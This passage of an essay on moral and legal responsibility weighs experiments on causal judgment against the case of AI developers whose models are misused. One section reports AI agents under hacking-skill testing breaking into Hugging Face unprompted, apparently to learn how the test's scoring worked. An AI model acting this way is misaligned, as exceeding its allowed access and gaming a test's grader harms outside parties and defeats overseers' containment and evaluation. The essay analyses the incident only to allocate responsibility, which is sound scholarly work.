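Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people's judgments reflect how firmly the outcome depended on each person. Someone who intends a result will usually find another way to it if the first is blocked, so the result depends less on anyone else. If this is right, some of our leniency toward a company whose model a fraudster used may rest on a guess that he would have found another model. It is better to make that guess openly, with evidence about the other models available to him.

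These judgments were about sudden and rather bizarre deaths, with the two causes seconds apart, and the ratings varied noticeably from story to story. None of the stories involved a tool that its maker had published for thousands of strangers to use, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to AI.

### Pens and bookends

Knobe and Shapiro use earlier experiments to explain how courts treat intervening acts. In one, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants are allowed to take but professors are not. In practice, both take them. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write an important message and has no pens left. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't, even though both had done the same thing and there would have been no problem if either had not taken a pen.

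Perhaps they simply wanted to blame the professor. Testing that required an outcome for which nobody could be blamed. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments on how one person's violation of a norm affects judgments about other people. In one story, Sue buys a left-hand bookend, and her husband Bill gets the matching right-hand one from a friend. Participants thought Sue was less of a cause of the couple's owning the pair if Bill had stolen his bookend than if he had bought it. Owning two bookends is not a harm, so they can't have been trying to spare Sue any blame.

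Bill's larger share of responsibility doesn't have to mean a smaller one for Sue, because people don't generally treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide up. *Causal superseding* cites experiments in which people judged each of several causes fully responsible when each was necessary for the outcome.

The philosopher Thomas Icard and colleagues have proposed a model that fits these results. The more normal an act seems, the more readily people imagine it happening. When they imagine that it did not happen, they ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur. When they imagine that it did, they ask whether the outcome would still have occurred if other things had been different. Suppose an outcome needs both an earlier act and a later one, and write *e* and *l* for how normal each seems, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simple version of the model, the earlier act's strength as a cause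 is

(1 − *e*) × 1 + *e* × *l*.

Suppose a release seems fairly normal, with *e* = 0.8. If the later act is also quite normal, with *l* = 0.9, the release scores 0.92. If the later act is a crime, with *l* = 0.1, the same release scores only 0.28. If either act would have been enough by itself, the formula reduces to *e*, so the later act makes no difference. Experiments have also found that the effect disappears in such cases.

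These findings are good evidence about which cause people will name when asked to pick one, and they may help predict what a jury will decide, but they can't show that the other causes did less. Sue's purchase did just as much to complete the pair of bookends when Bill was a thief as when he wasn't, and anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken. People who feel that a fraudster's wickedness makes the company's release less of a cause could easily be making the same mistake.

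Knobe and Shapiro have a better defence of the habit. A reasonable person can't guard against everything, so she concentrates on what normally happens. A driver should leave room in case the car in front stops suddenly, but she doesn't have to bulletproof her car because criminals sometimes shoot at people. This seems fair as long as the crime is rare. The defence is weaker for a developer who can look up thousands of altered models with their safeguards removed, because she has good reason to count misuse among the things that normally happen.

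Knobe and Shapiro also make an exception for people whose duty is to guard against the very wrong that occurs. Someone who looks after other people's jewels and leaves the safe unlocked can't use the thief's free choice as an excuse, since the safe is there to stop thieves. Knobe and Shapiro suggest that people's ordinary causal judgments make the same exception, but acknowledge that no study has yet confirmed this. A hosting platform that has promised to remove sexual images made without consent, and leaves them up after a complaint, is in much the same position as the person who left the safe unlocked.

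### When the intervening agent is an AI system

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to. METR investigated the incident and concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly a way to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Going by the public accounts, no person decided to attack Hugging Face.

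Hart and Honoré's principle requires a second person who acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge, so it does not apply if such a system is not a free agent. The intrusion is then more like the gale that pushed the bulldozer. The gale excuses the employee only if he had no reason to expect it, and a company that tests systems for hacking skill has good reason to expect some hacking.

People still made free choices along the way. Suppose other researchers had published a training method that helped make the agents so persistent. OpenAI's decisions to use the method and run the test would have come between its publication and the intrusion. Under the principle, these decisions would relieve the researchers of responsibility only if OpenAI's staff had intended the break-in or recklessly risked it. If the staff were merely careless, the causal chain would remain unbroken, as in the case of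 the driver and the doctor.

Blomberg lists conditions that are together sufficient for responsibility, including understanding the moral significance of what one is doing, being able to feel guilt, and having motives that did not come from manipulation that bypassed one's reasoning. Nobody has shown that current systems meet them, though some people may think that the agents were free enough to count. A system might be responsible in some other way, but under Hosein's principle a weak agent reduces other people's responsibility very little, as with the mayor. The exception for protective duties would also apply to OpenAI. Developers isolate a system during such a test to guard against it attacking something outside, so OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying that the system chose to attack.

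Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal should bear more of the cost than the employee because she wronged him. An AI system that is not a moral agent can't wrong anyone, and it has no money to pay Hugging Face. Any compensation due must therefore come from the people who built the system, trained it and ran the test, and they have no later wrongdoer to share the cost with.

The researchers who published the training method would not automatically owe compensation. They would owe it only if their method had given the agent the persistence that led to the damage and they had some reason to expect trouble of this kind. Their only defence would be that one of these conditions was not met. If a criminal had instead used the same method to train an agent and ordered it to attack Hugging Face, Hart and Honoré's principle would have cleared the researchers, even if they had known just as much and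 the damage had been just as great. It is hard to see why the criminal's involvement should improve the researchers' position, and that is a good reason to doubt that the principle should protect them in either case.
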